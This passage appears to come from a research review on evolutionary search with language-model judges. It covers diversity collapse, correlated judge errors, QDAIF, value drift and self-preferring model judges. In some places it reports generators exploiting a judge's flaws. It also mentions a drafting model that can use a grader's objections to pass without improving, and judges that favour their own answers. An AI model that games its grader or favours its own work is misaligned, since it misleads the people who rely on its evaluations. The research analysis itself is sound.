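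A fixed rule blocks only the kinds of answer it describes. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind of empty answer that had spread first in an earlier run. Exploitation began with a different kind of answer, 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300 steps. Fixed rules work better when they test for something every good candidate must have, as a proof checker does.

Clearer questions might also help. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses a language model in place of the fitness function and divides a vague task into specific requirements to make the model's judgements steadier. But in Wahi's tests, four rounds of tighter definitions and extra rules did not raise a judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, or five more directories out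 of 54. Krol and McCormack also found that reasoning first helped. Both tests measured agreement on fixed examples, though, and a judge can improve on those while remaining easy to exploit.

### Stopping earlier or selecting less strictly

Early stopping can help even if nobody knows what the judge's errors are. In the example with rare, large errors, stopping at 1,000 candidates gives an expected true value of 2.93, compared with 0.10 at a million. It is hard to know when to stop, because the judge's scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting point.

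A search can also continue but select less strictly. Suppose the program picks at random among the candidates that score above 3, instead of taking the one with the highest score. Among a million candidates, about 1,350 pass on their true value alone and about 100 pass only because of the bonus. The expected true value of the pick is then 3.06, far better than the 0.10 from taking the top score. Kwa and colleagues make the related point that an upper limit on the score prevents their catastrophic case.

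This protection weakens over many generations if offspring inherit the bonus. The descendants of flawed candidates would keep passing easily, while many descendants of good ones would fall below the threshold, so the flawed ones could gradually take over. The program would still need an independent check, such as asking people to rate a random sample every few generations. Early stopping suits open-ended search poorly because the search is meant to continue indefinitely. When the independent ratings start to fall, the search could instead return to an earlier point in its archive and continue with a different judge.

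## Why results become alike under a model judge, and what restores variety

A search for new images can end up producing mostly foxes, even if every fox is well drawn and the judge scores each one fairly. This diversity collapse has three possible causes. The generator, which produces the candidates, may keep producing similar ones. The judge may always score the same kind highest. Or the archive may keep displaying past winners, so that new work starts from them. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a more varied set of judges does little good if the generator draws only foxes.

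Each cause calls for its own experiment:

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Generate many candidates with no judge and no archive | The candidates are already alike |
| Judge | Have the judge and a group of people choose from the same varied candidates, with no archive | The judge's choices cover fewer kinds than the people's |
| Archive | Keep the generator and the judge, but display random archived results in place of past winners | Variety rises |

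The causes can also reinforce each other, so a complete test would try all eight combinations of two generators, two judges and two displays. No published study seems to have done this. In the Picbreeder replication, the drawing networks hardly ever produce a fox by chance, so the repeated foxes must have come from the judge, the archive or both. When a language model writes the candidates, as in OMNI-EPIC, the generator could also cause repetition.

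### Loops without a selector

Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected an image generator to a captioning model. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, the captioning model described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. Nobody chose among the pictures, and neither model received further training. Elgammal (2026) reports in *'Visual elevator music'* that the pictures soon settled on a few generic themes, such as cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes, however varied the starting prompts were. One run began with a prime minister poring over documents about a fragile peace deal and ended with an empty, formally furnished room.

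According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, the same thing happened with four different generators, four different captioning models, longer prompts and more randomness. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 but sometimes switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze thinks the motifs largely reflect what people take pictures of, because the models learned from those pictures.

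Some subjects survive such loops better than others. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started loops from photographs of six subjects. By the tenth round, fewer than 40% of the pictures descended from photographs of toilets still contained a toilet. Fire hydrants disappeared in a similar way, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not. Loops can also change the people in the pictures. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) started loops from human activities and emotions. They found that the people shown tended to become younger and, in the pictures of emotions, more often looked female.

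These loops show that results can become alike with no judge and no archive, but the generator may not be the only cause. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, so the captioning model determines which details survive, even though it never compares two candidates. Elgammal points out that details also get lost when people describe pictures. Without a control in which a chain of people take turns describing and drawing, it is unclear how much of the convergence is peculiar to AI models.

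Default images are more direct evidence about generators because they appear in a single step. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) use the term for near-identical pictures that a generator returns for unrelated prompts, usually because it does not recognise the words. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag", for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. They grouped more than 750,000 Midjourney pictures by visual similarity and looked for default images in groups whose prompts had little in common.

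Most users rarely see default images, because one familiar word in a prompt is enough to make the picture resemble something the generator learned in training. A search for novelty is more likely to produce them, and if it changes prompts at random, the most ordinary pictures may come from the strangest prompts.

Familiar prompts can also produce stock motifs. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-2's three pictures of "marriage" repeated wedding rings and hearts, and its three of "freedom" repeated open arms or released birds. Another model depicted the same words differently, so other readings are possible. Three pictures per word is a very small sample.

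Stories by language models often feature a character called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training.

### A preference for the typical

Developers train chatbots and many model judges on preference data, in which people compare two answers and mark the better one. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that people tend to favour the more typical answer, even when both are equally correct. The researchers call this typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding and notes that a judge that learned people's preferences perfectly would also learn this bias, and that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it.

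A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose several answers are equally good, and a judge gives each a bonus of α ln p, where p is the answer's probability under the original model. The usual training method rewards high scores and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. The best the model can then do is to give each answer a new probability proportional to

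p^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, the probabilities are squared and rescaled. Three metaphors that the model originally used 60%, 30% and 10% of the time would appear about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. An evolutionary search has no such penalty unless someone adds one, so the most typical kind of result can become more common with every generation.

Typicality bias therefore affects generators as well as judges, and a system that uses one model for both jobs has the bias at both stages. But preference training is not always the main cause of lost variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that in some model families, training on example answers reduces variety more than preference training does.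 It also reports that some models are more varied than the data they are supposed to imitate.

### Similar answers from different models

Different models often give similar answers, so using several may not restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times, and measured the similarity of the answers with embeddings. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

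The convergence is smaller than Jiang and colleagues' comparison suggests. They used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, as their reference point. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be much closer than that. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

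Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. That range is narrow, but people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and neither group of researchers has a matched set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

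These results concern what models write, and a model that writes predictable metaphors could still recognise a good unusual one. Jiang and colleagues also tested models as judges, comparing their scores with 25 human ratings for each answer. The models' scores matched the average human rating less well among answers that were similar in quality or that people disagreed about.

Some of this drop is unavoidable. If true quality and a judge's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.71. If quality varies half as much and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.45. The drop therefore doesn't show that models are especially bad at comparing answers of similar quality. But it matters for open-ended search, where many candidates are good in different ways and a judge's slight but steady preference can eliminate whole kinds of candidates.

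### Why a thousand copies are not a crowd

Since averaging cannot remove the errors that judges share, a large group may be worth only a few independent opinions. If every pair of errors among n judges has correlation ρ, independent judges would need a group of size

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

to do equally well. With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 judges count as 1,000/500.5, or about two. However many judges join, the number never exceeds 1/ρ.

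In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors (ρ) was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

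Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. On a test where models choose the better of two answers, a task closer to a selector's, the nine models were equivalent to only 1.99 independent judges. By the same method, groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

Choosing models from different developers helped little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

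Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a clear fall in correlation may achieve little. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces shared errors to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models using simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 within families, but their shared errors were only slightly lower, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type, shared errors were slightly higher across families.

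All of these tasks have right answers, and nobody seems to have measured ρ for models' taste in pictures or stories. The formula also assumes that the judges pool their scores, which Picbreeder's users never did. A thousand people whose tastes correlate at 0.5 could preserve many more than two kinds of picture if each person selected separately.

Copies of one model with the same instructions have no lasting tastes of their own, and their answers differ only by chance. Prompting the copies with different personalities is an attempt to give them such tastes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* found that large pools of these personalities increased variety but also added some noise.

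### Archives that repeat past winners

An archive can make results alike even if the judge has no preference. Suppose an archive starts with one fox and one mask, and each new session picks an archived image at random and adds another of the same kind. In the long run, the share of foxes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a one-in-five chance that one kind will make up more than 90% of the archive, and chance in the early picks decides which kind. If the display favours images that earlier sessions have often branched from, the more common kind's chance of being picked grows faster than its share of the archive, and nearly all new images can end up being of that kind.

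The default agents in the Picbreeder replication kept branching from the same images, as this account predicts. But a strong preference by the judge would produce the same pattern. Changing only the display would distinguish the two explanations, and the experiment's main conditions don't seem to have included that change.

The nearest evidence comes from people. In *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) studied about six million prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share image generators and the pictures they make with them. Over seven months, the wording became more formulaic as users adopted popular tags, though the subjects stayed much the same. The change in wording also appeared when the monthly samples were equal in size. Prompts with similar wording also went with less varied pictures. The number of monthly users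 more than doubled, so newcomers may account for part of the change, and the study did not compare people who saw the shared prompts with people who didn't.

An archive can also protect variety by keeping kinds that are currently out of favour, as quality-diversity search shows. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines this in a simpler setting, where statistical models learn repeatedly from their own output. Keeping old samples slowed the narrowing caused by a biased filter but did not stop it. When each round added its samples to the earlier ones without a filter, the spread of values stayed near its starting level of 2.0. With a biased filter, it fell to about 0.24, and when new samples also replaced the old ones, it fell almost to zero. In a mixture of common and rare kinds, the rarest disappeared completely in the runs with 100 and 300 samples.

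### Quality-diversity through AI feedback

Protecting rare kinds requires some way to recognise them. For robots, a program can measure height and weight, but no simple measurement separates a romance from a horror story. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF), a language model makes that distinction as well as judging quality. The method adapts MAP-Elites:

1. The researchers choose a topic, such as a story about a spy and a politician, and one or two axes of variety, such as romance to horror. They divide a single axis into 20 cells, or a pair of axes into 100.
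2. A language model writes the first texts, guided by three examples that cover the range of the axis.
3. The program puts texts from the archive into a prompt, and the model writes a new one like them.
4. A second language model answers whether the new text is a good story on the topic. The probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" is the quality score.
5. The same model answers whether the text is romance or horror, and the two probabilities determine its place on the axis.
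6. The text competes for its cell as in MAP-Elites, and steps 3 to 6 repeat.

The cells are narrower near the ends of the axis because a model's probabilities do not change evenly as a text becomes more romantic or more frightening.

The researchers compared QDAIF with four other ways of producing texts, running each method five times for 2,000 steps. They added up the best quality score in each cell, so a method could do well only by filling many cells with good texts. QDAIF did significantly better than all four on opinion pieces and stories. Selecting for quality alone was often no better than reusing a fixed prompt, and on the romance-to-horror axis it was often worse. This fits the idea that using a judge without niches narrows the search.

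Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF) used GPT-4 to write and judge poems in five genres and five tones, with a quality score of up to 10 for each of the 25 combinations. After 200 steps, QDAIF's total score averaged 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for poems written without instructions about genre or tone. But it left some combinations empty, including limericks. A version that told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for covered the combinations better. So did asking for poems in randomly chosen genres and tones, without any evolution. When people can list the kinds they want, asking for each one may be enough.

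### What people made of the texts

Six people rated samples of the opinion pieces and stories without knowing which method produced them. The table shows the averages. Quality is rated from 1 to 5, and the combined score also rewards covering different categories.

| Method | Combined human score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Fixed prompt, examples shuffled | 0.696 | 3.50 |
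| Selection for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Growing pool without selection | 0.606 | 3.30 |

QDAIF clearly led the fixed prompt in the model's scores, but this lead almost vanished in the human scores. However, the human test was a weak measure of variety. Raters sorted five texts per run into only three categories. The texts came from cells spread along the axis, so even a method that filled few cells could supply five fairly different ones. The raters were also members of the research team and their colleagues.

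The model agreed with a human rater about a text's category on the axes 73% of the time, exactly as often as two raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same category and it wasn't the neutral one, the model agreed with them 95% of the time.

The quality scores were less reliable. At the very top, they no longer tracked human ratings. When the search started without example texts, the human quality rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23, but the model's total score was only somewhat lower. The researchers suspect that the texts had evolved to satisfy the judge. Using embeddings as the judge gave worse results, because the top texts came to resemble the request itself, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods".

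The choice of axes caused another failure. When the researchers asked for variety between stories with a heroic spy and stories with a heroic politician, many of the texts focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. QDAIF does not reward texts for varying or preserving anything that the axes and the quality question leave out.

### Variety without fixed axes

Some later systems, such as OMNI-EPIC, keep the archive and the model judge but drop the fixed axes. *PRISM* (2026) describes many kinds of searches for code, mathematics and reasoning, and notes that their variety comes from prompts, archives, outside evaluators or the way a program picks words, rather than from the model itself.

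The easiest way to get more variety from a repetitive generator is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, chosen in advance, and all five increased variety as measured by embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled. Nobody assessed the quality of the new metaphors.

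Verbalized sampling, also proposed by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, relies on models being able to describe a range of answers even when they keep giving the same one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls gave the same one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the user can instead request five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and have an ordinary program pick one at random. This helps if the model can produce unusual answers but rarely does. It cannot add answers that the model is unable to produce, and a judge that favors typical jokes could still discard the unusual ones.

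### Variety that only the model can see

Most results in this area depend on a model to measure variety, so they may show only the variety that the model can detect. It can miss differences that matter to people, such as whether a story is in the first or third person. It can also count differences that people don't see, as may have happened with the captions of noise in the Picbreeder replication.

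Schaeffer and colleagues argue that no measure of variety in meaning has passed a proper test on the kinds of requests people now make. They cite an earlier comparison in which embeddings were the best automatic measure of variety in content but did worse than human raters. They add that having a language model rate similarity is circular, partly because models prefer text like their own.

The objection is weaker where people have checked the measure. QDAIF's raters mostly agreed with the model about which stories were romance and which were horror, so people can also see the variety on that axis. But the raters had no chance to report differences that the researchers had not thought of. Researchers could look for these by asking people to sort a mix of texts from several methods into groups of their own, then counting how many groups each method's texts fall into. Groups that no model-made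 axis separates would be candidates for new axes.

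## How the standard of selection drifts from what people value

Value drift, the growing gap between a judge's standard and what people value, can come about in four ways:

- People revise their criteria as they see results, while the judge keeps applying the old ones.
- The judge's verdicts change with the other material in front of it.
- A new version with different tastes replaces the judge.
- Developers retrain the judge or the generator on results that the search selected.

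The gap can be hard to notice. Suppose a judge and a person each score candidates by a weighted sum of several independent, equally variable traits. They start with the same weights, and each generation of selection moves the population one unit in the direction that the judge rewards. The judge's weights stay fixed, while the person's turn away by three degrees per generation. By the person's current standard, the population after t generations is worth

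t × cos(3t°)

The score by the person's standard is 8.7 after ten generations, peaks at 10.7 after 16 and falls to zero after 30, while the judge's own score climbs steadily to 30. If the judge had followed the changes in the person's standard, the person's score would have reached nearly 20. After ten generations the two standards still correlate at 0.87, so an ordinary test of agreement would give little warning of the drift.

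### People learn what they want by looking

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) use the term "criteria drift" for changes people make to their criteria while grading. They watched nine programmers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's answers, has the user grade some answers, and picks the automatic checks that best match the grades. The answers were lists of names and other entities taken from tweets.

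Five of the nine programmers wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of the nine began by rejecting any list with an entry that was not a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. On two occasions, one of these two gave an answer a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Participants needed criteria to grade answers, and they had to work out those criteria by grading. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, they gave an average score of 3.8 out of 7.

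These changes don't cancel out, unlike the random inconsistency of a tired rater. The sessions were short, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria depended on which answers the participants happened to see. They have no long-term data and argue by analogy with courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases come in. The argument is stronger for open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing things nobody has seen before. Attune, a scoring tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), likewise builds its criteria from the outputs instead of asking users to state them in advance.

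Telling the judge about the new criteria may not be enough. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 conversations about health. The answers stayed the same, but another model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite. A judge that follows its criteria should then reverse every verdict, but Gemma reversed only 16.8% and Llama 32.2%. Choosing between two verdicts at random would have reversed about half, so the judges seem to have relied mostly on a general impression of the answer. However, a small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites despite a manual check.

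### The same judge in a different context

A judge's standard can shift even if its instructions stay the same. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had three models choose between two summaries of a news article, then swapped the order of the summaries. After the swap, GPT-4 chose the other summary 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

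Showing each pair in both orders balances out a steady habit of choosing the first option, but the habit can vary between runs. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, examined repeated runs in which GPT-3.5 compared film summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by people. In two runs on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first summary 11% and 49% of the time. Over three runs, GPT-4's text received 54%, 66% and 70% of its choices. This was the most extreme case, partly because GPT-3.5 often failed to give a valid answer. The median spread between runs of the same comparison was only 1.2 percentage points.

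Such variation between runs is mostly noise, but it becomes drift if the search keeps changing the context in the same direction. For example, a judge might compare drawings only within the current generation. If the whole population gets darker, a drawing that would have looked too dark in the first generation may now be among the lightest, and the judge may select it. One remedy is to include a few unchanged drawings from the first generation in every comparison, as a fixed reference for checking whether new drawings are still improving. DarwinTunes made a similar check by having listeners rate music loops from its whole history together.

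A judge's memory is also part of its context, and longer memory made the Picbreeder agents more repetitive. Every round, Wahi restarts the models that diagnose failures and grade changes, so that their earlier opinions can't accumulate. Only the current instructions and a scorecard carry over, and people can read both. The model that drafts changes, however, remembers objections during a round's retries, which are limited to three of each kind. Wahi warns that this model can use the objections to satisfy the grader without getting better at the task.

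### Replacing the judge

Developers regularly replace their models, sometimes behind the same interface. Shankar and colleagues mention this as a cause of drift. In the Picbreeder replication, archives tended towards foxes and fishbones with Gemini 2.5 Pro and towards mushrooms with Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests how much replacing a model can matter.

Testing the new version against people's ratings does not rule out such a change. If two judges each correlate with people's ratings at r, their correlation with each other can be as low as

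2r² − 1

For r = 0.8, this is 0.28. Both judges would have the same agreement score, but they could take a search in very different directions.

Changing the judge's version can also disrupt an archive that stores scores. In MAP-Elites, for example, if the new judge scores half a point higher than the old one, slightly worse newcomers will replace better occupants across the map. Rescoring the whole archive with the new judge prevents this and requires one judgement per occupied cell.

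The alternative is to keep using the old version for as long as it is available. In the data that Żatuchin examined, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's abstracts over human ones 69% of the time in January 2024 and 71% a year later, on a somewhat different set of texts. A frozen version's choices can stay stable, but the preferences of the people it stands in for may change.

### Retraining on selected results

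Midjourney, an image generator, gives users four pictures for each prompt, and they pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train the next generator on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens if this cycle repeats.

They assume that a user who sees K pictures picks picture x with probability

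e^(r(x)) / [e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_K))]

where r is the reward, a number for how much people like a picture. If K is very large and the next generator reproduces the selected pictures perfectly, the share of each kind changes as follows:

new share = old share × e^r / (average of e^r)

Suppose a generator draws foxes, masks and landscapes, for which e^r is 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The table shows three rounds of retraining, first on selected pictures alone and then on a mixture in which half the data come from the original distribution.

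| Training data | Foxes | Masks | Landscapes | Average of e^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.70 |
| Selected only, round 1 | 35% | 35% | 29% | 2.06 |
| Selected only, round 2 | 51% | 34% | 14% | 2.37 |
| Selected only, round 3 | 65% | 29% | 6% | 2.59 |
| Half original, round 1 | 28% | 33% | 40% | 1.88 |
| Half original, round 2 | 32% | 32% | 36% | 1.97 |
| Half original, round 3 | 34% | 31% | 34% | 2.00 |

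With selected pictures alone, foxes make up over 97% of the pictures after ten rounds. But after the first round the three kinds are more evenly balanced than at the start, so checking variety then would have been reassuring. Masks become more common at first and then decline, because they are better than the average picture early on and worse than average later.

In this example, the average of e^r rises in each round by its variance divided by its average. The first rise is 0.61/1.70, or 0.36. This is the selection term of the Price equation, and the transmission term here is zero. The improvement depends on differences in reward, and retraining uses them up. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when a model is retrained only on selected data, the average approaches the highest value available at the start and the variance goes to zero. Several kinds can survive only if they share the same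 top reward.

They also show that, for very large K, t rounds have the same effect as preference training with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model. Users therefore train the generator just by enlarging their favourite pictures, and the penalty weakens with every round.

Adding original data stops the collapse. In the example, the mixture settles at about 38% foxes, 29% masks and 33% landscapes. For smaller K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if selected pictures make up less than 1/K of each training set, which is less than a quarter with four pictures per prompt.

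Experiments tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When selection favoured pictures that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the generator was drawing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second reward, the classifier's confidence in any class, favoured no class by design, but the proportions of the classes still became increasingly unequal, presumably because some are easier to recognise. When two-thirds of the training data were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose before levelling off.

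Real data are a limited remedy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a modest share of real data did not protect a generator against people who deliberately selected bad pictures. Old data also preserve only the old mix, so if people have come to like something new, the data must include recent human work or choices.

### When the standard changes along with the results

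Ferbach and colleagues assume that the reward stays fixed, which is not true of self-rewarding training. In that method, a language model writes several answers to each request, scores them, and is trained on the resulting preferences. The updated model then writes and scores the answers in the next round, so each new judge has been trained on the previous judge's choices.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend the theory to a reward that moves. They have human users in mind, but the same equations could describe a judge that trains on selected results. They represent preferences as a list of weights w on a picture's features. After each round, the weights move a little towards the average features of the generator's latest output, φ̄:

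new w = (1 − β)w + βφ̄

where β sets the speed. With selected data alone, every kind of picture can be an end point at which the generator draws nothing else and the preferences have shifted to match. Which one wins depends on where the system starts. With enough reference data, there is a single end point whatever the start.

The proofs cover only extreme cases. The first shows that a kind takes over completely if it already makes up more than three-quarters of the output and preferences are close to it. The second applies only if the share of selected data is below a limit that depends on how decisively users choose. The limit is one-sixth even for users who are almost indifferent, and about one part in ten billion at the setting in Wei and colleagues' main experiment.

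The experiment suggests that both patterns hold much more widely. A generator that began with about 10% aeroplanes reached over 95% in 20 rounds when the simulated users preferred aeroplanes, while users who preferred cats moved it towards cats. When 90% of the data were real photographs, both runs stayed close to an equal mix. But the preferences moved by only 1% per round, so at least 82% of the original weights remained at the end. The collapse would probably have looked much the same with fixed preferences, so these runs provide little evidence about preferences that change substantially.

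Concentrating reference data on the kinds that are about to disappear can reduce the amount of real data needed. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four rarer classes to keep at least 8% of the output. An equal mix of reference photographs missed this target when half the data were real and met it when 80% were. A mix chosen by their method met it with 33% real data, at about two-thirds of the cost.

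### A shared taste for model-written text

When a language model both writes and judges the candidates, as in OMNI-EPIC, the search may drift towards whatever traits of their own writing such models tend to select. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each described by a person and by language models. Models and people chose between a human description and a model's. The table shows how often each group chose the item described by GPT-4.

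| Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

People also preferred GPT-4's text for papers and films, so some of the models' preference there may reflect better writing. For products, people and models disagreed outright. The human figures are rough, since they come from only 13 research assistants.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the models may not have been responding to AI authorship itself. Relatedly, Żatuchin's reanalysis of about 21,800 choices suggests that the models barely favoured their own text over other models' text. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), while all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands,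 but the data are public. If models share preferences, switching to another company's model may not help here either.

A study of newer models did find a strong preference for their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

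self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

The average was 1.22 places, and it was positive for all eight models. Moving up 1.22 places means beating 1.22 more of the seven competitors, which raises the share beaten by about 17 percentage points. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Laurito and colleagues' judges always compared a model's text with a person's, so a preference for one model's text over another's could easily have gone undetected.

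### Is it bias or better judgement?

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour text they recognise as their own. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, accuracy exceeded 90%. The models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. On one of the two sets of news articles, swapping the labels showing who wrote each summary reversed the GPT models' preference.

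Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) offer a less dramatic explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to be unsure which answer is right, and may vote for its own bad answer more or less by chance. They therefore compared each judge's votes for its own bad answers with its votes for equally bad answers from other models. On one set of general requests, a small Qwen model gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6%, compared with about 33% for other models' inferior answers.

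Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summary task, the GPT models favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points. Some larger models still showed a clear bias, such as 19 points for the largest Qwen model on multiple-choice questions. For tasks without right answers, other language models judged which answer was worse, so the comparison would miss preferences that all models share.

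All eight judges in Ansari and colleagues' study moved their own answers up. Uncertainty is a less likely explanation for this, because an unsure judge should rank every answer closer to the middle, which would help the weakest models' answers and hurt the strongest models'.

Some self-preference is also justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) concludes that capable models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference appears mainly when the judge's own answer is wrong, and in those cases it is stronger in more capable models. For stories or research proposals, there is often no right answer to show whether the preference is justified. A model may write and judge by the same idea of quality, so a search can drift towards that idea even if the model does not recognise its own work.

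A judge's preference for its own writing can extend to models trained on that writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small student models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the three teachers compare the students. For each pair of teachers, they measured how much a student's win rate rose above its average across both judges when its own teacher was the judge, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher and 40% with the other, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. Scores averaged 24% to 28% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and 16% to 22% for Llama and Gemini, but were close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The effect grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data.

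Excluding models' judgements of their own work doesn't eliminate favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests whether judges favour other models from the same family, and Żatuchin reports its result as 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Retraining a search's generator on a judge's selections creates a similar relationship between the two, so the judge's scores may rise partly because the generator has picked up the judge's style.

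### Do people's tastes follow the models?

People might also come to like what models select because they see so much of it. Wei and colleagues cite three studies in support. One found that help from language models changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing, another that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions, and the third that AI help makes people's stories more alike. These effects on what people write and think while they have an assistant make a change of taste plausible, but none of the studies shows that people later prefer different pictures or stories.

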